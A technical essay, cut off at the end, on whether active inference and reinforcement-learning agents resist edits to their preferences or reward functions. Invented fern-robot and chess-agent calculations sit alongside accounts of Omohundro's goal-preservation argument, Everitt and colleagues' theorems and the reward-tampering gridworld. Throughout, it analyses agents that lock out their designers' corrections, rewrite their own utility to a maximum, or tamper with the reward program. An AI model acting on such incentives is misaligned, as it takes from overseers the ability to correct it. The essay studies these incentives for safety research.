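# Would an active inference agent resist edits to its own prior preferences?

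## How an active inference agent plans, and what an edit to its preferences is

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed, at first to explain the brain and later also to build artificial agents. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings, which it uses to infer their current state and predict the outcomes of its possible actions. Its goals are a probability distribution over outcomes, high for those it aims at and low for the rest, and it favours actions whose predicted outcomes come close to that distribution. Researchers call the distribution the agent's prior preferences and write it P(o|C), or C for short.

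Whoever chooses C may later want to change it, because the choice was a mistake or because circumstances have changed. According to an old argument, a rational agent has reason to protect its present goals, because a future self with different goals would serve the present ones less well. Whether an active inference agent would try to block a change to C for this reason depends on how it plans.

### The generative model

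*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard version of the theory for a world with finitely many states. At each moment the world is in a hidden state *s*, which the agent cannot see directly, and this state gives rise to an observation *o* (also called an "outcome"). The agent's generative model is its internal account of how observations come about. It includes a matrix A, which gives the probability of each observation in each state, and a matrix B for every action, which gives the probability of each next state given the current one. A vector D holds the agent's beliefs about the initial state. The designer then adds the preferences C, over observations or over states.

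When an observation arrives, the agent revises its beliefs about the hidden state by approximate Bayesian inference. It can then predict the results of a sequence of actions, π. B gives a predicted distribution over future states, Q(s|π), and A turns this into a predicted distribution over future observations, Q(o|π). Most of the literature calls π a policy. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, use "policy" for a rule that picks an action depending on the state and "plan" for a sequence settled in advance, which is clearer. The number of plans grows quickly with the number of steps. With four possible moves at each of four steps, there are 256 plans, and only six of them take an agent from one corner of a three-by-three grid to the opposite corner.

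Active inference writes an agent's goals as probabilities. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as an optimism bias, in which the agent's model rates preferred sensations as more likely than they would otherwise be and the agent then acts to make the model come true. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, give the example of a person who is "surprised" to have a body temperature of 35°C, which is both unexpected and unwelcome. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, object to combining these two senses of surprise. They distinguish the probability that the model assigns to an observation from the probability that the agent wants it to have, so they take C out of the generative model and treat it as a separate target distribution. Their approach is better for thinking about edits because it makes clear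 that someone could change the target without changing any of the agent's beliefs about the world.

### Scoring a plan

The agent gives each plan a score, the expected free energy G, and lower is better. One way to write it is as risk plus ambiguity:

G(π) = Σ Q(o|π) ln( Q(o|π) / P(o|C) ) + Σ Q(s|π) H(s)

The first sum, over observations, is the risk. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The second sum, over states, is the ambiguity. H(s) is the entropy, or spread, of the observations that state *s* produces, so a plan scores worse if it leads to states where the senses are unreliable.

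The same quantity also splits into pragmatic value and epistemic value:

G(π) = − Σ Q(o|π) ln P(o|C) − (expected information gain)

Pragmatic value is the expected logarithm of the probability that the agent's preferences assign to the coming observation. It is high when the agent expects to see what it prefers. Epistemic value is the expected information gain, or how far, on average, the observation will shift the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. Both enter G with a minus sign because the agent minimizes G. With natural logarithms, G and both values are measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Cooper and Velasquez (2026) emphasize this common unit in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* because it fixes the weight of information against preference at exactly one, while other methods have to tune it.

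The two forms agree in the following invented example. A robot waters a bed of ferns. The soil is either moist or dry, and a sensor shows green for moist and red for dry, correctly nine times in ten. The robot's preferences assign probability 0.8 to green and 0.2 to red. It can water from the mains, which always works; use a rain barrel, which is empty half the time; or leave the bed dry.

| Plan | Chance of moist soil | Risk | Ambiguity | Minus pragmatic value | Information gain | G |
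|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mains | 1 | 0.037 | 0.325 | 0.362 | 0 | 0.362 |
| Barrel | 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.325 | 0.916 | 0.368 | 0.548 |
| Leave dry | 0 | 1.146 | 0.325 | 1.471 | 0 | 1.471 |

The last column equals risk plus ambiguity, and it also equals the negative of pragmatic value, minus information gain. For the barrel, 0.223 + 0.325 and 0.916 − 0.368 both equal 0.548. The two calculations agree because ambiguity is the entropy of the predicted observations minus information gain, and risk is the negative of that entropy, minus pragmatic value, so adding them cancels the entropy. Champion and colleagues prove this result for partially observable decision processes in general.

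The barrel's row also shows the effect of curiosity. The robot learns nothing from the mains plan, since it already knows that the soil will be moist, but it does learn from the sensor reading after the barrel plan. That information is worth 0.368 nats, which reduces the gap between the two plans by two thirds.

Researchers agree on this algebra but disagree about where G comes from. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, points out that the standard formula, despite its name, is not the expected value of a variational free energy, the quantity that the agent minimises in perception. Deriving it takes two approximations that together make states and observations statistically independent, so no observation could carry information about a state. He would plan with a plain Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. Champion and colleagues find that they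 can recover all four formulas in circulation from risk over observations plus ambiguity, the form in the table, but that this form has no rigorous justification so far. Using risk over states instead has a justification, but lets them recover only two of the four. In defence of G, *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) traces its form to a path-integral version of Friston's free energy principle, the general theory behind active inference. Nuijten and colleagues obtain G by minimising an ordinary variational free energy after adding priors that favour informative plans, and *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) reworks the derivation. The dispute matters less for edits than it might seem, because Champion's and Nuijten's versions both keep a term that compares predicted with preferred futures, and a change to C acts through that term.

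### From scores to actions

An active inference agent does not simply take the plan with the lowest G. It turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax function:

Q(π) = exp(−γ G(π)) / Σ exp(−γ G(π′))

where the sum runs over all plans and γ is the precision. In the fern example a precision of 1 gives the mains 46 per cent, the barrel 38 per cent and the dry bed 15 per cent. At a precision of 8 the figures are 82 per cent, 18 per cent and about one in ten thousand. As γ grows without limit the agent always takes the best plan, and Cooper and Velasquez build their agent that way, to be rid of the parameter. Da Costa and colleagues relate precision to the confidence that dopamine neurons may encode.

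Some versions add terms inside the softmax, such as a prior over plans or a measure of how well each plan explains what the agent has already observed. To choose its next action, the agent can add up the probabilities of all plans that begin with the same action and take the action with the largest total. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) trained agents on the three-by-three grid described above and found that some agents rated failing plans above successful ones. These agents still usually reached the goal, because the successful plans together gave the right first move enough probability.

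The ratio of two plans' probabilities is exp(γ × the difference in G), so any resistance to an edit will come in degrees. A difference of one nat in favour of blocking the edit makes an agent with low precision (γ) somewhat more likely to block it, and an agent with high precision almost certain to.

### Preferences and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward. For many purposes, the logarithm of P(o|C) is such a reward. In the fern example, green is worth ln 0.8 = −0.223 and red is worth ln 0.2 = −1.609. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, convert a utility U(o) into preferences with a softmax, so that P(o) is proportional to exp(U(o)). Torresan and colleagues hold that choosing a preference distribution "effectively corresponds" to designing a reward function, and that active inference and reinforcement learning have more in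 common than many people in the two fields claim.

The probabilities have to sum to one, though, whereas rewards do not. If the designer raises green to 0.95, red must fall to 0.05 and its logarithm to −2.996. Adding ten to every utility changes nothing, because the softmax removes the constant. While C is fixed, this makes no practical difference, since a constant would shift every plan's score equally. It matters when an agent scores different futures by different objectives, as it might when it foresees an edit. Two reward functions that differ by ten everywhere represent the same preferences, yet an agent that scored each future by whatever reward was then in force would favour a change from the lower to the higher. Normalised preferences rule out that kind of inflation, but an edit could still bring the agent's expected cost under the new C close to zero by putting nearly all the probability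 on something that happens anyway.

Sajid and colleagues also point out that matching a distribution is not the same as maximising a reward. Suppose the fern robot can use an ageing pump that works seven times in eight. The predicted readings are then 80 per cent green and 20 per cent red, exactly the preferred distribution, so the risk is zero. G is 0.325, which is lower and therefore better than the 0.362 for the mains. A robot that maximised the expected value of ln P(o|C) would choose the mains, but the active inference robot, if its precision is high, chooses the ageing pump even though it fails more often. In terms of the other decomposition, it gives up some pragmatic value for the 0.175 nats it expects to learn by looking at the sensor afterwards.

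For the same reason, uncertainty about the outcome can lower a plan's score. A vague prediction lies closer to a sharply peaked preference than a confident prediction of the wrong thing does. Torresan and colleagues saw this in simulations, where agents with a single final goal assigned low risk to failing plans they had seldom tried. In the fern example, the barrel is equally likely to leave the soil moist or dry, and its score of 0.548 is well below 0.916, the average of the scores for certainly moist and certainly dry soil. An agent that has no idea what it would do after an edit may therefore score the edit less harshly than an agent that knows.

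### What counts as an edit, and what it takes to foresee one

A preference edit is a change to C that comes from outside the agent's own planning, such as a designer's correction. Suppose the gardener replaces the ferns with cacti and reverses the robot's preferences, to 0.2 for green and 0.8 for red. The sensor and taps work as before, so the robot's beliefs about them can stay as they are.

Some things that resemble edits fall outside the definition. Torresan and colleagues gave some of their agents a different preference distribution for each time step, to lead them through intermediate goals. The agent has the whole schedule from the start and plans with it, so a change of target at step three is not an edit. Learning about the world isn't an edit either, because it changes A and B but not C. An agent that learns its preferences from experience is a harder case, because its C changes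 without anyone editing it directly, and its own actions influence what it experiences.

A designer can still edit a preference that the agent cannot unlearn. Da Costa and colleagues suppose that organisms are born with some preferences, such as one for a body temperature near 37°C, and represent this by a prior so precise that no experience can shift it. In an artificial agent, such a prior is a set of numbers in memory, and a designer with access to that memory can overwrite them.

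The agent can foresee an edit only if its model contains a variable for it, such as a hidden state with the values "fern preferences installed" and "cactus preferences installed". It has a reason to try to influence the edit only if some of its actions change the probabilities of those values, which in the notation above means that the variable's B matrices differ between actions. If the edit will come at noon whatever the robot does, the robot can prepare for it but cannot prevent it.

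The standard models contain no such variable, though the mathematics allows one. Their hidden states describe the environment, and they take C as given. Champion and colleagues define their target distribution so that it may vary with the plan, but note that in most cases it will not. *Multi-Agent Digital Twins for Strategic Decision-Making using Active Inference* (2026) adds a hidden "context" state that an agent infers from its observations and that selects which observation model applies. A variable for an edit could work the same way, with the context selecting a C instead of an observation model.

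Three questions then settle how a given agent will treat an edit.

1. Does the agent represent the edit, and can its actions make the edit more or less likely?
2. Whose preferences score the future after the edit, those the agent has now or those the edit will install?
3. Whose preferences does the agent expect to choose its actions after the edit?

Suppose the gardener is due this afternoon to edit the robot's preferences, and the robot can lock its settings panel without penalty. Afterwards it will make one watering decision, at high precision, choosing between using the mains, using the barrel and leaving the bed dry. If the robot's model has no variable for the edit, locking the panel leaves every score the same, so the robot resists no more than a thermostat would. If the model does have that variable, locking the panel means the robot will go on to use the mains, and G is 0.362.

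If the robot leaves the panel open, its score depends on the answers to the other two questions. A robot that scores the afternoon by the preferences it will have then predicts that it will leave the bed dry and that a red reading will be as welcome as a green one is now. It gets 0.362 again and has no reason to lock the panel. A robot that scores the afternoon by its present preferences, and expects its edited self to leave the bed dry, gets 1.471. Locking the panel lowers its score by 1.109 nats, which makes it three times as likely to lock as not at a precision of 1, and about seven thousand times as likely at a precision of 8. A robot can also score by its present preferences while planning as though they will keep choosing its actions. It then wrongly predicts more water from the mains whatever the gardener types, so it gets 0.362 either way and leaves the panel alone.

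I calculated these figures for an invented robot; they don't come from a published experiment. They also assume the agent makes the later decision only when the time comes. An agent that compares fixed sequences of actions has no later decision to hand over, because each sequence already includes the afternoon's watering.

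## Agents that can rewrite their own utility functions

The fern robot locks its settings panel if it judges the afternoon by its present preferences and expects its edited self to act differently. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives*, presented at a conference in 2008, that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification. Others then tried to prove this, and their proofs show which features of an agent the argument depends on.

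### The goal-preservation argument

Omohundro's systems have a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and they choose the action with the highest expected utility.

1. The system predicts the consequences of its actions and takes the action that best serves its goal.
2. Some actions change the system's own software, and a change to its goal affects everything it does afterwards.
3. After such a change the system will choose its actions to serve the new goal, which will usually serve the old one less well.
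4. The system decides now, with the old goal, so it rates the change as a loss and avoids it.

The argument also covers edits by other people. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro imagines a robot whose utility function rewards it only for winning at chess. If someone tried to make the robot value checkers as well, it would resist, because the change would lead it to play less chess. He calls this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

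Omohundro allows some exceptions. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference lecture, describes three, all of which arise because a utility function has to be physically stored. A function could refer to itself, for example by counting the time during which the stored function equals zero, and the best way to satisfy it would then be to overwrite it. A function could take up so much memory that the system benefits from deleting parts it never expects to use. And a system in a conflict might give itself a desire for costly revenge and show this to its opponent to deter an attack. Omohundro credits this last idea to Carl Shulman. In 2013 he added that a system that expects its operators to shut it down might accept modified goals instead, and that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. In all these cases the system still judges the change by the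 goals it had before.

Steps 3 and 4 are the weak points. An agent might judge the future by the goals it will have at the time, in which case the loss in step 4 disappears. It might also fail to predict that its new goals will determine its later actions, and so never notice the loss in step 3.

### Hibbard's proposition

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proved one version of the argument. In his model, a policy takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action and the policy that will choose the action after that. A policy can return itself as its successor, in which case the policy stays the same. The value of a policy is the utility of the present history plus the discounted value of what follows under its successor. The formula uses the same utility function at every step, so the agent always judges its successors by its present goals.

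His Proposition 4 is that the optimal policy, π*, always picks itself as its successor. He proves it by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, switching to another policy, π′, were worth strictly more than staying with π*. Then there must be some next observation after which π′ is worth more than π*. The utility of the history up to that point is the same under both policies, so the advantage of π′ must come from the action and successor it picks next. But π*, by definition, picks the action and successor with the highest value, so π′ cannot have that advantage.

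The proposition assumes that the discount rate is constant, that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, and that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. Under the second assumption, the agent stays as it is whenever a rewrite would be equally good. The third rules out anyone who, like the gardener, edits the agent from outside.

Hibbard argues that the same reasoning does not stop an agent from improving its beliefs. The agent has to correct them using past observations, because if it tried to evaluate a better predictive model by looking ahead, its forecasts would come from the old model.

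### A model in which each action picks the next utility function

Hibbard's agent stays the same partly because he stipulates how it breaks ties. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) drop that stipulation in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and also consider agents that value the future in other ways. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. It can keep its goals by choosing its current utility function. The environment then returns a percept (an observation, sometimes with a reward), and the cycle repeats. All utilities lie between 0 and 1, as does the discount factor *d*, which reduces the weight of later utilities.

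In a second version, the agent picks its next policy directly. The two versions are similar because, for any policy, one can write a utility function that makes it optimal by giving maximum utility only to the actions the policy would choose. In both, the agent can make any modification at any time. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate this power because if an agent with unlimited access to its own goals leaves them alone, an agent with less access will too.

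They compare three ways of valuing a choice. Below, *h* is the history including the latest action and percept, E is the expected value, π is the agent's present policy, and *V* is the value of everything that follows. The subscript on *u* shows which utility function is used for scoring, and *V* with the subscript *t* uses the present one throughout.

- Hedonistic: Q = E[ uₜ₊₁(h) + d V(h, π) ]
- Ignorant: Q = E[ uₜ(h) + d Vₜ(h, π) ]
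- Realistic: Q = E[ uₜ(h) + d Vₜ(h, πₜ₊₁) ]

The hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it has just chosen. The ignorant and realistic agents both use their current utility function, but the ignorant agent assumes that its current policy will choose its later actions, while the realistic agent expects the policy its modification installs, πₜ₊₁, to choose them. Everitt and colleagues tabulate the differences as follows.

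| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy that chooses later actions | Attitude to self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | Promotes it | Becomes an agent that only tries to survive |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | Current | Future | Avoids it | Resists modification |

The hedonistic row has "either" because the result for that agent is the same whichever policy it expects to act.

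Three fern robots foresaw the gardener's edit. The one that locked its panel was a realistic agent, the one that scored the afternoon by its future preferences was hedonistic, and the third was ignorant. An agent can be ignorant in this sense even if its world model describes self-modification correctly, because the value function it maximises may not use that knowledge.

### The chess agent and the three theorems

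Everitt and colleagues illustrate the model with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility is the reward it receives, which depends on whether its moves are legal and who wins. A bug also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always equals 1.

An example with invented numbers shows how each agent would evaluate this command. Suppose every step is a complete game, worth 1 if the agent wins and 0 if it loses. The agent wins 60% of games when it tries, but only 10% after the rewrite, when it has no reason to try. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent must choose between keeping its utility function and replacing it during the first game.

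| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

Without a rewrite, all three agents expect 0.6 per game, for a discounted total of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. With the rewrite, the hedonistic agent expects to get 1 for every game under the new function, for a total of 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep winning six games in ten, so its total stays at 6. The realistic agent expects 0.6 from the current game and 0.1 from each later game. The later games add 0.9 after discounting, for a total of 1.5.

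Theorem 14 generalizes the first row by showing that always installing the constant function is an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent. No utility can exceed 1, so no future can be worth more than 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d), and the constant function reaches that maximum whatever the agent does in the world. Afterwards, the agent's only concern may be to keep the new function in place. In the chess example, if a designer restored the old function, the agent's score would fall from 10 to 6, so the hedonistic agent also has a reason to block a correction. Everitt and colleagues consider this the most serious of the three failures because an agent that only tries to survive could be hard to stop, though they add that a rewritten agent might equally not care whether anyone shuts it down.

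The prior preferences, C, have to sum to one, which rules out this exact rewrite, but a hedonistic fern robot that could edit C could set it to match whatever readings it predicts. Every plan would then have zero risk and a G of 0.325, which is the ambiguity, so the robot would rate a dry bed as highly as a watered one.

Everitt and colleagues prove in Theorem 15 that the ignorant agent's value function gives the same value to two policies that differ only in which modification they make at one point. The agent predicts its future as though its present policy will choose every action, and neither its beliefs nor its utilities depend on which modifications it has made, so it predicts the same future under both policies. It therefore has no reason to seek or avoid a modification. It may modify itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer, which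 the paper counts as a kind of self-modification. In the chess example, it might type the command because doing so doesn't lower the value it calculates.

By Theorem 16, if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good, as judged by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. If the current policy chooses optimally by the original function, the agent may still consider a successor that would act worse after some possible percept. The agent's beliefs give every percept a probability above zero, so this flaw lowers the successor's expected value, if only slightly. Keeping the current policy is then strictly better, and the agent will not pick the flawed successor. Any successor it does pick must be optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to the next step.

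Theorem 16 improves on Hibbard's proposition because it holds however the agent breaks ties. Hibbard showed that an optimal non-modifying policy exists, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this is true even of ignorant agents, for whom not modifying is one of many equally good options. Theorem 16 does allow a realistic agent to modify itself in ways that don't lower its expected utility, such as by installing faster code that behaves the same way. The theorem also covers only the situations the agent reaches, so a successor could behave badly in circumstances that its own choices will never bring about.

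A realistic chess agent will therefore leave the command alone, but it may still cheat. Its utility function takes the reward as input, and the theorem does not rule out tampering with the chessboard program to make the reward high after a lost game. In his lecture, Omohundro warns of a similar problem with a robot whose utility function is the number in a register that counts its wins. The robot can increase the number without playing.

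### Why the realistic agent resists its designers

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. They measure harm by how much utility the agent can expect under its original utility function, given what it will actually do. If the designers chose the wrong function, the agent will preserve their mistake, and Everitt and colleagues write that when designers want to change the function, the agent "will resist such changes."

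The agent would resist a correction to its utility function for the same reason it doesn't type the command. Suppose the designers realise that the chess agent should be teaching beginners and plan to replace its utility function after the current game. The corrected agent would win three games in ten. Under its present function, a realistic agent values the future with the correction at 3.3 (0.6 for the current game plus 2.7 for later games), compared with 6 if it prevents the correction. It would therefore block the change if doing so reduced its expected utility by less than 2.7. It would not resist an edit that improved its chess.

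Everitt and colleagues do not prove that the agent will resist edits by its designers, because their model has no designers and so no action that would stop them. Extending their result to such edits is a small step, since a realistic agent that compares futures with and without a new utility function does not need to know who installed it.

They mention two further problems with the realistic agent. If designers build an agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people value, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. The same problem arises in active inference when an agent learns its preferences from experience. An agent that sometimes acts at random to explore may also want to remove the randomness, because it usually lowers expected utility. Active inference agents avoid part of this second problem, because G already rewards information and a successor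 that stopped seeking it would score worse. But they still choose among plans with a softmax, which adds randomness, so an agent that could raise its own precision would have a similar reason to do so.

### What the model assumes

The agent in the model knows exactly what each modification does. Everitt and colleagues say an important next step is to relax this assumption, so that an agent must learn what its modifications do. A realistic agent might mistake the command in the chess program for an ordinary move and type it. The theorem would not apply to this agent, because its predictions would be wrong.

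Theorem 16 also requires that neither the agent's beliefs about the environment nor its utilities depend on which modifications it has made. This excludes all three of Omohundro's exceptions. The utility function that measures how long its own stored copy equals zero depends directly on a modification. A taste for revenge deters an opponent only if the opponent's behaviour depends on it, and memory freed by deleting part of a utility function is useful only if the modification changes what the agent can do. The requirement also excludes the bargains with marketers and victors, because they need someone who responds to the change. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a realistic agent would accept a new goal in exchange for something it wants.

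The theorems also describe agents that always choose the best option, so any disadvantage, however small, rules out a rewrite. An agent that chooses by softmax will sometimes take the worse option, and a rare mistake of this kind can be hard to undo. For example, suppose a realistic fern robot can install the cactus preferences itself before a single watering decision. With the same scores as in the locked-panel case and a precision of 8, it makes the change about once in seven thousand choices. After about five thousand such choices, it has about an even chance of having done so at least once. It would then protect the cactus preferences as strongly as it had protected the old ones. The theorems are further from describing large language models, which do not explicitly compute any of the three value functions and are not explicit active inference planners.

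Finally, only the agent makes changes in this model. Everitt and colleagues refer readers to earlier work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring for a model in which the environment can alter the agent. That second kind of model covers designers who correct an agent, and a later gridworld, analysed with causal diagrams, includes a user who can correct the agent.

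## The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, where a user can correct the reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a gridworld in which a user can correct the agent's reward function and the agent can avoid the user.

They distinguish the implemented reward function, which is the program that computes the agent's reward, from the intended one, which would reward the task the user has in mind. The user hopes the two will eventually match, but this depends on conditions such as the agent leaving the program's source code alone. An agent that breaks these conditions to influence the implemented function is tampering with it. By this definition, dodging a correction is tampering, as is rewriting the program.

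### The grid

The world is a grid of five rows and five columns. It contains one diamond, two rocks, a wall and, in the top right-hand corner, a goal area. The agent moves a rock or a diamond by walking into it. Two tiles in the bottom left-hand corner hold the reward parameters, Θdiamond and Θrock (Θ is the Greek letter theta), and each parameter is either +1 or −1. At every time step the agent receives

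R = Θdiamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θrock × (rocks in the goal area)

A rock or diamond in the goal area therefore counts again at every step until the episode ends.

The user wants diamonds, so the intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the implemented reward function starts with these signs reversed. Stepping on a parameter's tile changes that parameter's sign, and stepping on the user's tile sets both parameters to their intended values. The user is directly below the agent's starting point and the wall is to the agent's right, so the agent has to step onto the user or go round to the left, which takes two extra moves. The user requires that the agent not walk round the user or step on the parameter tiles.

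### What each agent does

A standard reinforcement-learning agent maximises the reward it will actually receive. When it plans at step k, it adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over all later steps t, where Sₜ is the state of the grid and Θₜ is the pair of parameters in force at step t. Everitt and colleagues compare it with agents that add up R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead, using the parameters in force at step k to score every later state. They call this current-RF optimisation (RF stands for reward function) and trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code.

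A current-RF agent can show time inconsistency (TI). For example, it might push rocks into the goal area and then, after the reward parameters change, remove them to make room for diamonds. A TI-considering agent accounts for this by predicting that at each later step it will act on the parameters in force at that step. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current parameters would govern all its later actions.

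The table below compares the agents' scores for three courses of action at the start. Each score is the reward per step once the objects are in place, assuming the goal area has room for all three. The scores follow from the reward formula but aren't in the paper, which describes only the resulting behaviour.

| Agent | Step on the user, then leave the tiles alone | Avoid the user and the tiles | Avoid the user and set both parameters to +1 |
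|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| TI-considering | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| TI-ignoring | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The standard agent does best with both parameters at +1, because then all three objects earn a point. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an optimal standard agent will set them that way and collect all three objects. Meeting the user would not prevent this, since the agent could set the rock parameter back to +1 afterwards.

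The TI-considering agent always uses its initial values, which score a rock as +1 and a diamond as −1. If it meets the user, its later self will bring in the diamond and leave the rocks, for a score of −1. If it sets both parameters to +1, its later self will bring in everything, for a score of 2 − 1 = 1. It scores highest, at 2, if nothing changes, so it avoids the user and the tiles and gathers rocks. Avoiding the user takes two moves and gains the agent three points a step for the rest of the episode.

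The TI-ignoring agent expects to gather two rocks whatever happens to the parameters, so it has no reason to change or protect them. The shortest way to the rocks passes over the user, where the user corrects the parameters. From the next step on, the agent plans with the corrected parameters and gathers the diamond as the user intended. If the user were standing in a far corner instead, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks.

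These are the agents of the 2016 paper under new names. Everitt and colleagues note that "TI-considering" replaces "realistic". The standard agent corresponds to the hedonistic one, and the TI-ignoring agent to the ignorant one. The behaviour in the grid agrees with Theorems 14 to 16, except that the standard agent can't simply award itself the maximum reward, because it has only four settings to choose from and must still push the objects into place.

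Everitt and colleagues deduced what optimal agents would do in this grid but report no experiment with it. They did train agents on a related grid, which Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. It is based on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. The reward function begins by correctly rewarding diamonds, but there are more rocks than diamonds, so an agent can earn more by pushing the reward word over to rocks. A standard agent quickly learned to do this, while a current-RF agent did not and was much better at collecting diamonds. The current-RF agent had learned separate value functions for rocks and diamonds, and it acted on whichever one the current reward description selected. Since this grid has no user, the experiment tested whether an agent would rewrite its reward function,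 but not whether it would accept a correction.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

To explain these differences, the gridworld paper uses causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for utilities, and circles for everything else, such as the state of the grid. The agent maximises the expected sum of the utilities. A solid arrow from one variable to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow from a variable into a square means the agent knows that variable when it makes the decision.

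Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, describe a system that recommends posts and tries to maximise clicks. In their diagram, arrows run from the posts to the clicks, from the posts to the user's opinions, and from the opinions to the clicks. The path through opinions means that the system might gain clicks by changing what the user thinks, which its designers don't want.

An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. In a diagram, this requires a chain of arrows, all pointing the same way, from one of the agent's decisions through the event to a utility. If no such chain exists, the agent has nothing to gain by influencing the event, whatever the probabilities and rewards are.

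A chain of arrows doesn't prove that there is an incentive, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, separate the graph, which contains only the arrows, from the model, which adds the probabilities. In the fern example, a chain leads from locking the panel to the edit, then to the afternoon's watering and then to the sensor reading. The graph is the same whether the gardener is going to install cactus preferences or retype the current ones. But a robot that foresees the result and judges it by its present preferences gains 1.109 nats by locking the panel in the first case and nothing in the second.

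Everitt and colleagues define this more exactly in *Agent Incentives*, where a diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one model that fits the diagram has that incentive. For problems with a single decision, they prove that their graphical tests are sound and complete. If a diagram fails the test, no model that fits it has the incentive, and if it passes, at least one does. Passing therefore shows only that the incentive is possible. The proofs don't cover the gridworld as it stands, because the agent makes many decisions, possibly with different parameters each time. The argument about the gridworld relies mainly on the simpler point that an agent cannot gain by influencing something that has no effect on its reward.

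### The path that carries the incentive

The gridworld diagram covers three time steps. A₁ and A₂ are the agent's actions, S₂ and S₃ are the states that follow, Θ₂ is the pair of parameters at step 2, and R₂ and R₃ are the rewards.

For the standard agent, the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂ represents earning reward by moving objects, which is what the user wants. The path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ represents earning it by changing the parameters. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim (Claim 1) that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its implemented reward function. They write "may" partly because the diagram can show only that such a goal is possible. They also note that tampering gains nothing if the function already gives the maximum reward in every state. The incentive does exist in this grid, because changing the parameters is worth 3 in the table and leaving them alone is worth 2.

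For a current-RF agent, Θ₁ scores every later state, so the arrow from Θ₂ to the reward disappears. A TI-considering agent still has a longer path:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

The agent's first action moves it towards or away from the user, which affects its parameters at step 2. Those parameters determine its next action, which moves a rock or a diamond. The agent at step 1 scores the result by its current parameters, so it can improve its score by keeping them the same at step 2. This is Omohundro's argument as a graph, with the arrow from Θ₂ to A₂ representing his third step, in which the new goal controls the agent's behaviour.

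The diagram treats the agent at each step as a separate agent, because each may be maximising something different. An agent that will choose well anyway has no need to manipulate its own later decisions. So if a variable affects the reward only through those decisions, the agent's only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. Here the next decision belongs to an agent that may have other goals, so the earlier agent has a reason to control that decision.

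Claim 2 is that, under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for its implemented reward function is to preserve it. "Preserve" is meant loosely, since the agent does not object to a new function if every action that is optimal under it is also optimal under the old one. For example, a TI-considering fern robot would not object to the gardener raising its preference for green from 0.8 to 0.9 if it would still choose the mains.

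For the TI-ignoring agent, the arrow from Θ₂ to A₂ also disappears, because the agent plans as if Θ₁ would choose that action too. No path then leads from Θ₂ to any reward. Claim 3 is that a TI-ignoring agent lacks an instrumental goal to influence the implemented function, provided that two of the three assumptions hold. Claim 3 omits the "may" used in Claims 1 and 2 because a diagram can establish that an incentive is absent.

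### What the claims assume

The assumptions correspond to arrows that the diagrams leave out. Together they make up what the 2016 paper called modification independence.

The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines can read it, they may react to it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. Such an agent could welcome an edit, or even ask for one. Claims 2 and 3 both require privacy because others' reactions can change the states the agent cares about, whether or not it thinks about its own later behaviour.

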